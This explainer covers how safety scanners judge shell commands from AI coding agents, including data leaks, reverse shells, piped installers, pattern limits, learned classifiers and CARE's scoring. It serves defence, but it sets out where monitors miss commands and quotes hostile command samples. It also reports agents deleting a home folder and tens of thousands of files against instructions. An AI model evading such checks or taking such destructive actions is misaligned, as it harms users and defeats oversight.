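A scanner is most likely to catch a leak when one command both reads a file and sends it away. In one of grith's examples, `cat` reads `/etc/passwd` and pipes it to `curl`, which posts it to a web address. grith scores the command 12.0 and denies it. Running a shell command adds 1.0, piping output into `curl` adds 4.0, and using `curl` to reach another machine adds 3.5. The remaining 3.5 come from a warning about login details in the web address, which looks like a false match because the address has none. The denial is reasonable,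 but none of the points are for the file itself, which contains no passwords.

Leaks can also happen in separate steps. Suppose that an application keeps crashing and Ana asks her agent to send the project to the supplier's support team. The agent packs the folder and, after some more work, uploads the archive:

```
tar -czf support.tgz .
curl -F "file=@support.tgz" https://support.example.com/upload
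```

The `tar` command creates an archive inside the project, and the `curl` command sends it to the supplier, as Ana asked the agent to do. If the folder contains a `.env` file, the archive does too, and the supplier receives the project's passwords. Neither command mentions a credential. A rule could stop every upload, but the alert would show only `support.tgz`, and Ana would approve the upload because it matches her request.

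Liu and colleagues exclude multi-step leaks from CARE's scope, but log searches can connect the steps. One analytic in MITRE ATT&CK's entry on private keys looks for access to `~/.ssh` followed by unusual shell activity or network connections. Like any log search, though, it may find the leak only after the key has left the machine.

A scanner could do something similar by recording that a session has read a credential and prompting the user about every later network command. In Ana's case, it would first have to detect that packing the folder meant reading `.env`. It would also interrupt much ordinary work, because an agent that reads `.env` to fix a setting in the morning may push code, install packages and call test servers for the rest of the day. Prompting only for destinations the project has never used would reduce the interruptions, but an upload to a familiar service can also leak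 a password.

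## How do scanners recognise reverse shells and downloaded code?

In a reverse shell, the victim's computer connects to another computer, whose user can then type commands into a shell on the victim's machine and read the results. Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell Activity via Terminal* notes that even computers on a private network are vulnerable, because the connection is outgoing.

In an ordinary remote login, the user's computer connects to the server. If a stranger tried to log in to Ana's laptop this way, her router or her company's firewall would normally block the attempt. But both allow outgoing connections, which she needs to browse the web, so a reverse shell makes the laptop connect to the stranger's computer instead.

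An agent could delete a home folder by mistake, but it would probably not open a reverse shell by accident. If it opens one outside authorised security testing, the most likely explanation is that someone planted an instruction. A scanner can therefore treat a clear reverse shell match as more severe than most deletion matches.

### A connection with a shell attached

Rules for reverse shells match commands that attach an interactive shell to a network connection. An interactive shell waits for commands and responds to each one. Neither the connection nor the shell is suspicious alone, because `git pull` and `npm install` open network connections and the harness starts a shell for almost every command the agent runs.

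Every program on a Unix-like system starts with three channels, called standard input, standard output and standard error. In a terminal window, these lead to the keyboard and the screen, but a reverse shell redirects them to a network connection.

One common sign of a reverse shell is the text `/dev/tcp/` followed by an address and a port, the number that identifies a service on a machine. It looks like a file path, but Bash opens a network connection when a redirection uses it. *Suspicious Reverse Shell Command Line* (Roth, 2019) is a rule in Sigma, an open format that many security products can import. It lists 25 fixed strings to search for in logs, and a match on any of them triggers a high-severity alert. One of the strings is `bash -i >& /dev/tcp/`, in which `-i` makes the shell interactive and `>&` sends its output and error messages to the connection.

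frack113 (2021), in *Suspicious Use of /dev/tcp*, includes the same string but also `echo >/dev/tcp/`, which people use to test whether a port is open. A developer who wants to know whether a database has started may run exactly that. A scanner that borrowed this list should ask the user about a match instead of denying the command. Even Roth's narrower list has a string with no shell in it, `nc -lvvp`, which makes the network tool netcat wait for a connection. A developer might use it to check what data a program sends.

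### Fetching a script and running it at once

Downloaded code raises the same problem, except that the suspicious form is also a standard way to install software. This is a shortened version of the official installation command for the programming language Rust:

```
curl -sSf https://sh.rustup.rs | sh
```

In a command such as `curl <url> | sh`, `curl` downloads a script and the pipe passes it to `sh`, which executes it. The script is never saved as an ordinary file, so neither the user nor the scanner can read it before it runs. Each half of the command is harmless by itself, since programmers routinely download data with `curl` and run scripts with `sh`.

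An invented rule can require both halves and the pipe between them:

```
\b(curl|wget)\b[^|]*\|\s*(sudo\s+)?(ba|da|z)?sh\b
```

The part `[^|]*` matches any run of characters other than a pipe. The pattern matches the Rust command but not `curl -s https://example.com/prices.json | jq .`, which only formats data. It also doesn't match a download piped into `shasum`, which calculates a checksum, because `\b` requires the shell's name to end after `sh`.

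Other interpreters need more care. `curl` piped into `python3` runs the downloaded text as a program, but `curl` piped into `python3 -m json.tool` treats it as data and prints it neatly. An interpreter that receives no file name or other instruction takes its program from the pipe. Elastic's *File Downloaded by Curl/Wget and Piped to Interpreter* (2026) therefore searches the logs for `curl` or `wget` with a web address and, within one second, an interpreter that ran without arguments under the same parent process and in the same folder. It excludes downloads from the machine itself and those that `curl` or `wget` saved to a file.

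Public rules differ in the severity they assign to such a command. Elastic rates it medium and notes that approved installation scripts can cause false alarms. Palo Alto Networks' *Run downloaded script using pipe* (2026) rates nearly the same behaviour "Informational". *Curl Usage on Linux* (Bencherchali, 2022) rates any use of `curl` low.

Gupta (2025), in *Suspicious Download and Execute Pattern via Curl/Wget*, chose high severity for a combination of three signs in one command: a path ending in `/curl` or `/wget`, a temporary folder, and `sh -c`, which runs a string as a command. The description speaks of a download followed by immediate execution, but the three signs don't establish that. This command has all of them and executes nothing it downloads:

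```
sh -c "/usr/bin/curl -o /tmp/prices.json https://example.com/prices"
```

A harness may well wrap every command in `sh -c`, in which case only the other two signs carry any information.

A piped download command includes the script's address, so a team can allow installers from a short list of trusted addresses, as Elastic recommends. The address identifies who serves the script, but the script itself can change from day to day. For other addresses, a scanner could block the pipe and suggest that the agent save the script to a file first. The agent can then show the file to the user, and the scanner can read it before the agent runs it.

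This would still not address package managers, which also download other people's code and often run parts of it during installation. MITRE's *Ingress Tool Transfer* (2017) lists them with `curl`, `wget` and `scp` as ways for attackers to bring in tools. A rule that blocked every package installation would make an agent nearly useless for software work. Red Canary's *Ingress Tool Transfer* cites "countless legitimate reasons" for transferring tools and offers no general remedy.

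### Two ATT&CK tactics for one command

The label Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) fits both families, but a rule's author can be more specific. Each command runs something in a shell and also communicates with another machine, so it can carry a label for each:

| Command family | Execution | Command and Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell over a plain TCP connection | Unix Shell, T1059.004 | Non-Application Layer Protocol, T1095 |
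| Script fetched and run at once | Unix Shell, T1059.004 | Ingress Tool Transfer, T1105 |
| File fetched but not run | None | Ingress Tool Transfer, T1105 |

Command and Control is the tactic of communicating with compromised systems to control them. MITRE's *Non-Application Layer Protocol* cites a campaign in which attackers used a reverse TCP shell to do this. That title refers to connections that don't use a higher-level protocol such as the web's HTTP. The tactic's name can mislead when applied to a file download, since Ana's agent is not under anyone's remote control when it fetches a price list.

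Rule authors label these commands differently. Elastic labels its rule for piped downloads with Unix Shell and Application Layer Protocol (T1071), which covers attackers who send commands through ordinary traffic such as web requests. Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) seems to fit the download of a single script better. Elastic also lists the rule under the Defense Evasion tactic, although it created the rule in August 2026, four months after ATT&CK split that tactic in two.

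MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020), the entry for Unix Shell, now includes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had an AI agent, Claude Code, run shell commands, including `nc` (netcat). The agent was the attacker's tool, so a scanner on a developer's laptop would not have detected the commands.

### Broad rules with a classifier behind them

Patterns that match fixed strings miss any reverse shell written another way, while broader patterns also flag harmless port checks. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that Google's security team uses to try to avoid both problems. First, deliberately loose rules in YARA, a pattern language that malware researchers use, collect anything that might be a reverse shell. A small machine-learning classifier then discards the false alarms.

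The sample rule contains four patterns and leaves room for more:

| Pattern | Text that matches |
|---|---|
| `$s1` | `connect` or `bind` |
| `$s2` | `subprocess` or `pty` |
| `$s3` | `/dev/tcp/` or `/dev/udp/` |
| `$s4` | `sh` |

A command becomes a candidate if it contains `$s1` and `$s2`, or `$s3` and `$s4`. The rule ignores case and matches parts of words, so `grep -rn "connection is empty" src/` qualifies because "connection" contains `connect` and "empty" contains `pty`. The rule can be this loose because it only sends candidates to the classifier and doesn't interrupt the developer.

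The classifier has the harder job. Momeni and colleagues give five pairs of commands that look alike to a pattern:

| Program | True alarm | False alarm | What the false alarm lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Connects to another machine and hands over a shell | Runs another program in a simulated terminal | A network connection |
| Bash with `/dev/tcp/` | Attaches an interactive shell to a connection | Checks whether a port on the same machine is open | An attached shell |
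| `socat` | Waits for a connection and attaches Bash | Waits for a connection and attaches `cat`, which only repeats what it receives | An attached shell |
| `nc` | Connects and starts a shell | Checks whether a port on a test machine is open | An attached shell |
| Perl | Connects and passes what it receives to a shell | Picks a network address out of some text | A network connection |

The `socat` command that correctly raised an alarm waits for a connection and gives a shell to whoever reaches the port. Strictly, this is a bind shell, because a reverse shell connects outwards, but a defender would still want to know about it.

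The second pair shows why tuning by hand is frustrating. Only the dangerous Bash command contains `>&`, so an engineer may require it in the rule. This removes the false alarm, but it also makes the rule miss other reverse shells, because `>&` is only one of several ways to attach a shell to a connection.

#### Training on commands that a model wrote

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and companies have few real reverse shells to use. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) describes an earlier detector that used examples generated by filling in templates with blanks for the shell, address, port and so on. This method produces many commands, but each has the same structure as one of the templates.

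Momeni and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write the examples. A framework called Simula first builds a tree of reverse-shell techniques, sorted by program and then by method, and a second prompt checks the tree for gaps. For each example, Simula picks a branch, generates a specific scenario and then writes a command of 10 to 200 characters. A critic prompt checks whether the command fits its label and, separately, whether it doesn't. Simula discards the example unless both answers indicate that it fits. A similar process produces harmless commands from ordinary administration and scripting. Simula made 10,000 examples of each kind in about 20 minutes.

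For comparison, a human expert spent several days collecting 70 dangerous and 3,500 harmless commands. The test commands came from a year of investigated tickets at Google, with verified attacks and harmless commands that closely resembled them:

| Training data | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| 100 generated commands | 0.83 |
| 1,000 generated commands | 0.93 |
| 20,000 generated commands | 0.95 |
| 3,570 commands collected by hand | 0.88 |

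These are the best scores at any threshold, so a team that has to fix its threshold in advance should expect somewhat lower scores. The test also started from tickets. A reverse shell that nobody had noticed would have had no ticket, so the test couldn't count it as missed.

The classifier replaces network addresses and numbers with placeholders, then counts short sequences of words. On this task, this simple method did as well as two elaborate models that represent the meaning of a whole command as a list of numbers. Momeni and colleagues think that the part of a command that reveals a reverse shell is usually short, and that the elaborate models miss it when the command is long. The simple classifier could suit a second stage in front of an agent, because counting words takes very little time. Some scanners use a language-model judge as the second stage instead.

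#### A year of logs and a ticket every two days

In another test, the team compared a model trained once with a model retrained every day on the analysts' decisions. The influence of each decision faded to nothing over 180 days. Both models classified a year's worth of distinct commands from Google's logs:

| Flagged by | Reverse shells | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 43 | 21 |
| Only the model trained once | 0 | 86 |
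| Only the retrained model | 10 | 9 |

The model trained once raised 150 alarms, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 29%. The retrained model raised 83, of which 53 were correct, a precision of 64%. These results are less encouraging than the F1 scores, though even 29% is impressive when nearly every command in the logs is harmless. The comparison can't give a detection rate because nobody labelled the commands that neither model flagged.

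The live system covers tens of thousands of machines. These are its average daily volumes for reverse shells:

| Stage | Events a day |
|---|---|
| System logs | 250 billion |
| After the loose rules | 70,000 |
| After the classifier | 5 |
| Tickets, after merging duplicates | 0.48 |

An analyst thus gets about one ticket every two days. The number is low partly because the system sets the classifier's threshold both to perform well on labelled examples and to produce about as many tickets as the team has time to investigate. A scanner's author could limit the number of questions in the same way, but a developer who tolerates few questions would then get a less sensitive scanner.

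Google's classifier runs after the loose rules and can only cancel their alerts, unlike the classifier in goose, which could only add alerts. It removes nearly all the false alerts but can't catch a dangerous command that the rules missed, so the rules have to be broad.

### Which process started the shell

Once a command is running, the operating system's records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the command's wording. They show which process (the parent) started another (the child), and which process opened a network connection.

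Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell via Child* (2023) combines the same two elements as the text rules. It triggers when a shell or `socat` makes or accepts a connection with another machine and, within five seconds, the same process starts running a shell, either interactively or because `socat` was told to attach one. The rule ignores connections within one machine, so the Bash port check from Google's second pair wouldn't trigger it. Elastic's related rule, *Potential Reverse Shell via Suspicious Child Process*, excludes netcat commands with `-z`, the flag for checking a port.

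*Linux Reverse Shell Indicator* (Roth, 2021) detects a possible reverse shell from a single event, a connection from Bash itself to a remote address. Other programs, such as `curl` or `ssh`, normally make these connections, so one made by Bash is unusual enough to be worth an alert.

Knowing which process started a shell can help a scanner even without a network record. A database or web server answers requests and seldom has a reason to start a shell, so when one does, an attacker may have exploited a flaw in it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* describes rules of this kind that AI agents wrote in 2026. One agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, drafted rules from published research on software flaws. Another, running Anthropic's Mythos, attacked machines in a test network to see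 what the rules missed.

One rule, dated 13 July 2026, flags an SSH client that starts a shell with `-c`. It exempts server-side programs and a few routine commands. Its ATT&CK technique IDs are T1059.004, T1190 (exploiting a public-facing application) and T1203 (exploiting a client program).

A legitimate SSH client can start a shell in this way, although the rule's description states that it never should. OpenSSH's `ProxyCommand` setting, used to reach a server through an intermediate machine, makes the client run a command through the user's shell. The Centre found no false alarms when it ran a version of the detection on three days of its own data, but an organisation that relies on this setting could see many.

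The agents also tested the detection against five variants of the attack. The original version caught two, and the revised version caught all five. One of the missed variants ran inside the SSH client and never started a child process, so the detection had no parent-child pair to find. The agents added network records to catch it. The revised version's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents had revised it until it caught these same variants. The exercise produced eight new rules, and the Centre says the pipeline did in under an hour what usually takes between several hours and a week. Analysts still reviewed each rule before it went into use.

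These rules can detect a reverse shell that started inside a harmless-looking test run, but as with any log search, an attacker may already be using the shell by the time they do. Elastic's rule for piped downloads, for example, runs every five minutes.

Agents also make parent processes weaker evidence, because a harness routinely starts shells. Elastic's *Curl or Wget Spawned via Node.js* rule flags `curl` when Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, starts it directly or through a shell. A harness built on Node.js would trigger this rule whenever its agent fetched a page with `curl`. MITRE's guidance for macOS treats a shell that starts outside the Terminal app as suspicious, and every command from an agent in a code editor fits that description. A security team could exempt the harness as a parent and keep checking the processes further down. For example, if a database that the agent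 started for a test opens a shell, that is as unusual as it would be on any server.

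## Why can a text pattern not settle what a command will do?

A scanner checks a command before it runs, so it has to predict the outcome without the operating system's records of what the command did. The command's text only partly determines that outcome. The shell rewrites the text before acting on it, the programs it starts contain their own instructions, and the same line can do different things in different folders.

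### From written words to executed words

Suppose Ana asks her agent to find the open tasks in her notes. The variable `DOCS` holds the text `README.md plan.md`, and the agent runs this:

```
grep "to do" $DOCS ~/notes/*.txt
```

The shell doesn't pass these words to `grep` as they stand. The Open Group's standard lays down four steps, always in the same order:

| Step | What the shell does | Words afterwards |
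|---|---|---|
| As written | Nothing yet | `grep`, `"to do"`, `$DOCS`, `~/notes/*.txt` |
| 1. Tilde, parameter, command and arithmetic expansion | Replaces `~`, variables, embedded commands and sums with their values | `grep`, `"to do"`, `README.md plan.md`, `/Users/ana/notes/*.txt` |
| 2. Field splitting | Cuts unquoted results of step 1 at the spaces | `grep`, `"to do"`, `README.md`, `plan.md`, `/Users/ana/notes/*.txt` |
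| 3. Pathname expansion | Replaces `*` and similar signs with the names of matching files | `grep`, `"to do"`, `README.md`, `plan.md`, `/Users/ana/notes/april.txt`, `/Users/ana/notes/may.txt` |
| 4. Quote removal | Removes the quotation marks | `grep`, `to do`, `README.md`, `plan.md`, `/Users/ana/notes/april.txt`, `/Users/ana/notes/may.txt` |

The shell has turned the four written words into six, and only `grep` is unchanged. The scanner checks its patterns against the first row, but `grep` receives the last row.

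The steps also vary between shells. Bash starts with an extra step, brace expansion, as GNU's *Shell Expansions* explains, so `mkdir {src,test}` creates two folders. Zsh, the default shell on Macs, doesn't split variables at spaces unless the user changes a setting, so `grep` would look for a single file named `README.md plan.md`. In *Critical incident*, a thread about a deleted Documents folder on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one reply warns that the two Windows shells, cmd.exe and PowerShell, treat brackets in folder names differently. A single quoting mistake can then make a command delete the wrong folder.

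A scanner could imitate some of this by looking up `DOCS` and listing the files in `notes`. But the first step can also run programs. One of the standard's examples is `${x:-$(ls)}`. If `x` is unset or empty, the shell runs `ls`, a program that lists files, and uses its output. Otherwise, it uses the value of `x`. A scanner would generally have to run an embedded command to find out which words it produces, before deciding whether the command is safe to run.

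Expansion can also make an ordinary script dangerous by accident. The web developer Judis describes a script that set `TARGET_DIR` to `plugins` and then ran `rm -rf "$TARGET_DIR/"`. As long as the variable has its value, the line deletes one folder. If the variable is empty, only the slash remains, and the target is the root folder. (The version of `rm` on most Linux systems refuses to delete the root folder by default, but a path with more after the slash gets no such protection.)

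Writing the variable as `${TARGET_DIR:?}` prevents this, because if the variable is empty, the shell reports an error instead of starting `rm`. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) models expansion as moves between seven states and has a separate end state for such errors. A regex can check whether the script contains the `:?`, but not whether the variable is empty.

### Parentheses inside parentheses

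Before the shell can expand an embedded command, it has to find where that command ends. In this line, one embedded command contains another:

```
echo "Project: $(basename "$(pwd)")"
```

`pwd` prints the path of the current folder, `basename` shortens it to the last part, and `echo` prints "Project: shop". The second quotation mark opens a new quoted text inside the outer parentheses rather than closing the first. The Open Group's standard requires the shell to process such nesting recursively, applying the same rules to each inner part, however deep the nesting goes.

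A regular expression in the strict mathematical sense can't pair up parentheses nested to arbitrary depth. It is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. To pair up parentheses, the machine has to track how many are still open, but a machine with 20 states can distinguish at most 20 counts. Once the nesting gets deep enough, two different counts lead to the same state, and the machine treats them alike even though they need different numbers of closing parentheses.

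This limit probably matters less in practice than it does in theory. Agents seldom nest commands more than two or three deep, and a strict regex can spell out a few levels. Many practical engines also go beyond the strict definition. Perl and the widely used PCRE library, for example, support recursion:

```
\((?:[^()]|(?R))*\)
```

Here, `(?R)` means "the whole pattern again". The pattern matches an opening parenthesis, then any mixture of other characters and complete pairs of parentheses, and then the closing parenthesis. The Rust regex library that aster uses does not support recursion, which helps it avoid the slow worst case of backtracking engines.

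A recursive pattern doesn't reproduce the shell's rules either, because a parenthesis isn't always part of the syntax. For example, `echo "$(grep -c ')' notes.txt)"` prints the number of lines in a file that contain a closing parenthesis, but the pattern would wrongly treat the quoted parenthesis as the end of the embedded command. The rule's author could add exceptions for quotation marks, backslashes and comments, but the pattern would gradually become a parser, a program that works out the structure of a line, written in a notation poorly suited to it.

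Even a perfect pattern of this kind would show only that `$(pwd)` is an embedded command. Even with recursion, lookahead and the other additions, a pattern can match only the characters in the line, which don't include the path that `pwd` prints.

### Programs that a command only names

The command `python3 report.py` could draw a chart or delete a folder. The scanner could also search the contents of `report.py`, but that file may load others, or do something different depending on the date or a server's reply.

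In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can examine the text of every possible program and always correctly determine whether the program will behave in a particular way, such as deleting a certain file. This holds for any behavior that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not apply to properties of the text itself, such as whether it contains the word "delete".

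One line of shell is enough to show where the difficulty comes from:

```
./simulate && rm results.csv
```

In `simulate && rm results.csv`, the `&&` makes the shell run `rm` only if `simulate` finishes without an error. Suppose `simulate` doesn't touch `results.csv` and never reports an error. Then the line deletes the file if `simulate` finishes and leaves it alone if `simulate` runs forever. A checker that could always predict the deletion could therefore always predict whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

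Useful scanners are still possible despite the theorem. It covers all possible programs, and a checker might still be right about every command that one agent sends in a year. It also covers only checkers that must always return yes or no. A scanner that can return "ask" could, in principle, never allow a dangerous command, because it would allow only what it can show to be harmless and ask about everything else. In the example, such a scanner does not need to predict what `simulate` will do, because `rm results.csv` is reason enough to ask.

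The theorem does imply that this cautious scanner will ask about some harmless commands, however much its author improves it. (Strictly, the proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have far too many possible states for the difference to help.)

A scanner that cannot ask about a doubtful command has to guess whether to allow or refuse it. One of the language-model judges that Liu and colleagues compared with CARE could answer only SAFE or DANGEROUS. If its reply was unreadable, the software allowed the command.

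Tools that analyse shell scripts without running them have similar limits. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) mentions ABash, an analyser for Bash scripts that found bugs in several open-source projects. ABash may miss some problems and report others that aren't real, because so much in the shell language depends on what happens while a script runs.

### The same line in another folder

Even when you know exactly what a program does, the result of running it depends on the state of the file system. `rm` is small and well documented. *Caruca* (2025) notes that with a single operand and no flags, it succeeds only if the operand is a simple file, and fails if the operand is a folder or doesn't exist. The analyser Shseer therefore uses a description of each command that states what must be true of the file system before the command runs and what will be true afterwards. This lets it reason from a starting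 state to a result, which a text pattern can't do because it has no starting state.

The current folder is part of that state. Suppose an agent runs `cd old-version` on one line and `rm -rf build` on the next. If `old-version` doesn't exist, the first line fails, the shell stays in the current folder, and the second line deletes the current version's build folder. Joining the two commands with `&&` would have prevented the deletion. BestHub, a site with tutorials for system administrators, lists failed `cd` commands among the hazards of `rm`.

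A command's effect also depends on the user's shell settings. Many developers define `rm` as an alias (a short name for a longer command) for `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before each deletion. Under The Open Group's standard, a separately started shell doesn't inherit aliases. The same `rm` command that prompts Ana in her terminal may therefore delete files immediately when her agent runs it in a new shell.

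Two accidents that developers reported in 2026 show how much can depend on a variable or a link.

### A test that deleted a home folder

In August, Sebastien Guillemot lost a home folder of about 700 GB to a test of a script meant to make deletion safe. Guillemot (2026) recounts in *Bad news* that his agents kept filling up `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and empty it afterwards.

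During a review of the design, a safety classifier switched the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. This model found that a symbolic link inside `/tmp` could cause a deletion to remove files elsewhere. It wrote a script meant to delete only inside `/tmp`, then tested it on the home folder.

The accounts differ on what went wrong. Guillemot writes that the test tried to delete the home folder and the protection didn't work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the check correctly identified the home folder as dangerous, but the cleanup after the test reused the same variable. This invented test has the same fault:

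| Step | Value of `target` |
|---|---|
| Create a scratch folder and store its path in `target` | `/tmp/test-41` |
| Store the home folder's path in `target` and confirm that the script refuses it | `/Users/ana` |
| Clean up with `rm -rf "$target"` | `/Users/ana` |

If the second step had used its own variable, the third step would have deleted the scratch folder. The third step's text would be the same in both versions.

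If the agent ran the test from a file, the command available to a scanner at dispatch was probably something like `bash test.sh`, which contains no deletion. A scanner that checks only shell commands might also have missed the deletion when the agent wrote the file, since agents often write files with a separate editing tool.

If the agent sent the whole test as one command, the scanner received both the deletion and the line that set the variable. A pattern that looks for `~` or `$HOME` as the operand of `rm` would still have missed the deletion. It would have matched the December 2025 deletion, where `~/` was in the `rm` command itself. A scanner has to track the variable's value from one line to the other to connect them.

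By Guillemot's own account, the command may have been the new script's name followed by `$HOME`. If so, the scanner could have read the target but not what the script would do with it. A rule that blocked every command with the home folder as an argument would have prevented the loss, but it would also block `ls "$HOME"`, which only lists the folder's contents.

Guillemot got most of his data back from GitHub, session logs and other fragments on the disk.

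### 614 folders that led elsewhere

Another developer reported in a Reddit post that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, so the details are hard to check.

The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-options data, and had told the agent to leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last required a fresh test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the working files.

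The project's own script could build the copy but couldn't refresh an existing one. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent therefore wrote a cleanup script. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. It also deleted most of the project's Git data. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore their contents.

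The agent's script included a guard against following links, but reports disagree about why it failed. TechRadar writes that the guard protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. Centrum.cz writes that the guard checked for symbolic links, which are technically different from junctions.

When the command was dispatched, a scanner could probably have read little more than the name of a Python script, perhaps with the old test copy as its argument. That argument would have looked fine, because the old copy was the right folder to delete. Reading the script as well might have made matters worse, because it contained a guard against links, which most reviewers would find reassuring.

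A scanner that looked inside the folder could have found the 614 junctions and flagged them. But it would also have had to account for how the script treats junctions, because programs treat links differently. On Linux, for example, `rm -rf` removes a symbolic link inside a folder but not the files the link points to.

### A preview that looks like a deletion

Patterns also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text because it contains a dangerous-looking string. To preview a deletion, BestHub suggests putting `echo` in front of it:

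```
echo rm -rf build/*.tmp
```

The shell expands the `*`, and `echo` prints the resulting command without running it. This is a good habit because it lets the user check the command before it affects any files. The line also triggers goose's `rm_rf_root` pattern, which matches `rm -rf` followed by a slash.

The obvious repair is to require `rm` at the beginning of the line. The table shows what this change does to three commands, and what happens if the rule's author then tries to fix its side effect:

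| Where `rm -rf` must appear | `echo rm -rf build/*.tmp` (harmless) | `cd shop && rm -rf ~/` (dangerous) | `git commit -m "Document make clean && rm -rf dist/"` (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | False alarm | Caught | False alarm |
| At the beginning of the line | Allowed | Missed | Allowed |
| At the beginning or after `&&` | Allowed | Caught | False alarm |

Agents constantly write `cd` and a folder name before a command, so the second version of the rule would miss deletions in their most common form. The third version catches them again but also brings back a false alarm. It is still better than the first version on these three commands. Refining a pattern can reduce both missed threats and false alarms, as long as the dangerous and harmless commands differ in their text.

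*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures a similar tradeoff, but for invalid commands rather than dangerous ones. Its verifier checked 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. When it tested only whether the shell could parse a command and find the program, it caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. The full version, which also compares a command's flags with those in the tool's help pages, caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but rejected 10% of the valid ones. Some of these false alarms may occur because help pages often leave out flags that work.

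No pattern can distinguish a harmless command from a harmful one when their text is identical. `rm -rf "$target"` is an ordinary way to clean up after a test, but in the invented test above it deletes Ana's home folder. Flagging the line would interrupt her agent after almost every test that cleans up this way, while allowing it would also allow the deletion of her home folder.

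## What do parsing, path checks, a second reviewer and a sandbox add?

A scanner can extract more information from a command's text than a list of regexes does, and other safeguards can cover part of what the text doesn't show. CARE combines several of these additions. Liu and colleagues publish its weights and thresholds, so anyone can calculate its verdicts by hand.

### From raw text to four scores

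CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form. In one pass, and without running the command, it removes wrappers such as `bash -c "..."`, tidies quotation marks and escape characters, and decodes some encoded text. In one published example, the words of a deletion command are split across several variables and joined with `eval`, which executes text as a command. CARE turns this back into `rm -rf /var/log/*`. It also keeps the original text so rules can match either version.

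CARE's rewriting can't fill in `$target` in `rm -rf "$target"` if an earlier command set the variable, because CARE receives the path of the home folder but not the shell's current variables.

CARE then parses the standard form into a syntax tree, which shows which words belong to which command. These are simplified trees for two lines that a regex confused in the previous section:

```
cd shop && rm -rf ~/
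├── cd    operand: shop
└── rm    flags: -rf    operand: ~/

git commit -m "Document make clean && rm -rf dist/"
└── git   subcommand: commit    flag: -m    message: (quoted text)
```

The regex for `rm -rf` after `&&` flagged both lines. In the tree, only the `&&` in the first line separates two commands, so a rule that uses the tree can flag the deletion and ignore the message.

CARE also uses the tree to give each command a structure score, which is the highest of the scores that apply. A pipe into an interpreter, as in `curl <url> | sh`, scores 1.00, `eval` scores 0.90, one embedded command inside another scores 0.60, and an ordinary pipe scores 0.05. If the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command.

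Next, CARE looks up the command head in a list of about 250 programs to estimate what the command means. The last column shows how much each class adds to the total, in which meaning counts for 30%:

| Class | Examples | Base score | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` | 0 | 0 |
| Writes local files | `cp`, `mkdir` | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Not on the list | Any other program | 0.35 | 0.105 |
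| Transfers over a network | `curl`, `rsync` | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Starts other commands | `bash`, `eval` | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Changes rights or permissions | `sudo`, `chmod` | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| Sets up persistence | `crontab`, `systemctl` | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Destroys data | `mkfs`, `shred` | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A command's flags and targets can raise its base score. For example, CARE raises the score of a `chmod` command that gives every user full access, and it has special checks for `find` because `find` can start a shell.

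The path score comes from the table of sensitive files described earlier. Before checking a path against that table, CARE expands `~` (so `~/` becomes `/Users/ana`), follows symbolic links up to a fixed depth and resolves relative paths. The published categories list the root folder and system folders but not the home folder, so catching the December 2025 deletion would probably depend on the pattern rules. The pattern score is the weighted confidence of the strongest matching rule.

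### Adding up the evidence

CARE combines the four scores, each between 0 and 1, in a weighted sum:

total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

By default, CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15, denies one with a total of 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as borderline. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds using a separate set of commands, and they note that the total is not a probability.

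Two of their examples fall in the borderline band for different reasons. One is the harmless deployment mentioned earlier, in which `rsync` copies a build folder to another machine. The other uses Bash's `trap` command to run a script when the shell exits, which is a form of persistence.

| Evidence | `rsync` copy | `trap` command |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.40, network transfer | 0.60, starts another command |
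| Path | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern | 0.75, copy to another machine | 0, no rule matches |
| Structure | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345 | 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 |
| Judge's decision | Allow | Deny |

The harmless command scores nearly twice as high as the dangerous one, so no threshold on the total could allow the copy and block the `trap` command. The copy is also very close to the limit. If the agent piped the output into `tail` to see only the last few lines, that ordinary pipe would add 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. On paper, this brings the total to exactly 0.35, and CARE would deny the command without asking the judge.

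CARE has two other modes, which change only the thresholds:

| Mode | Borderline band | Unlisted program, 0.105 | `trap` command, 0.18 | `rsync` copy, 0.345 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 to 0.20 | Judge | Judge | Deny |
| Balanced (default) | 0.15 to 0.35 | Allow | Judge | Judge |
| Auto | 0.20 to 0.50 | Allow | Allow | Judge |

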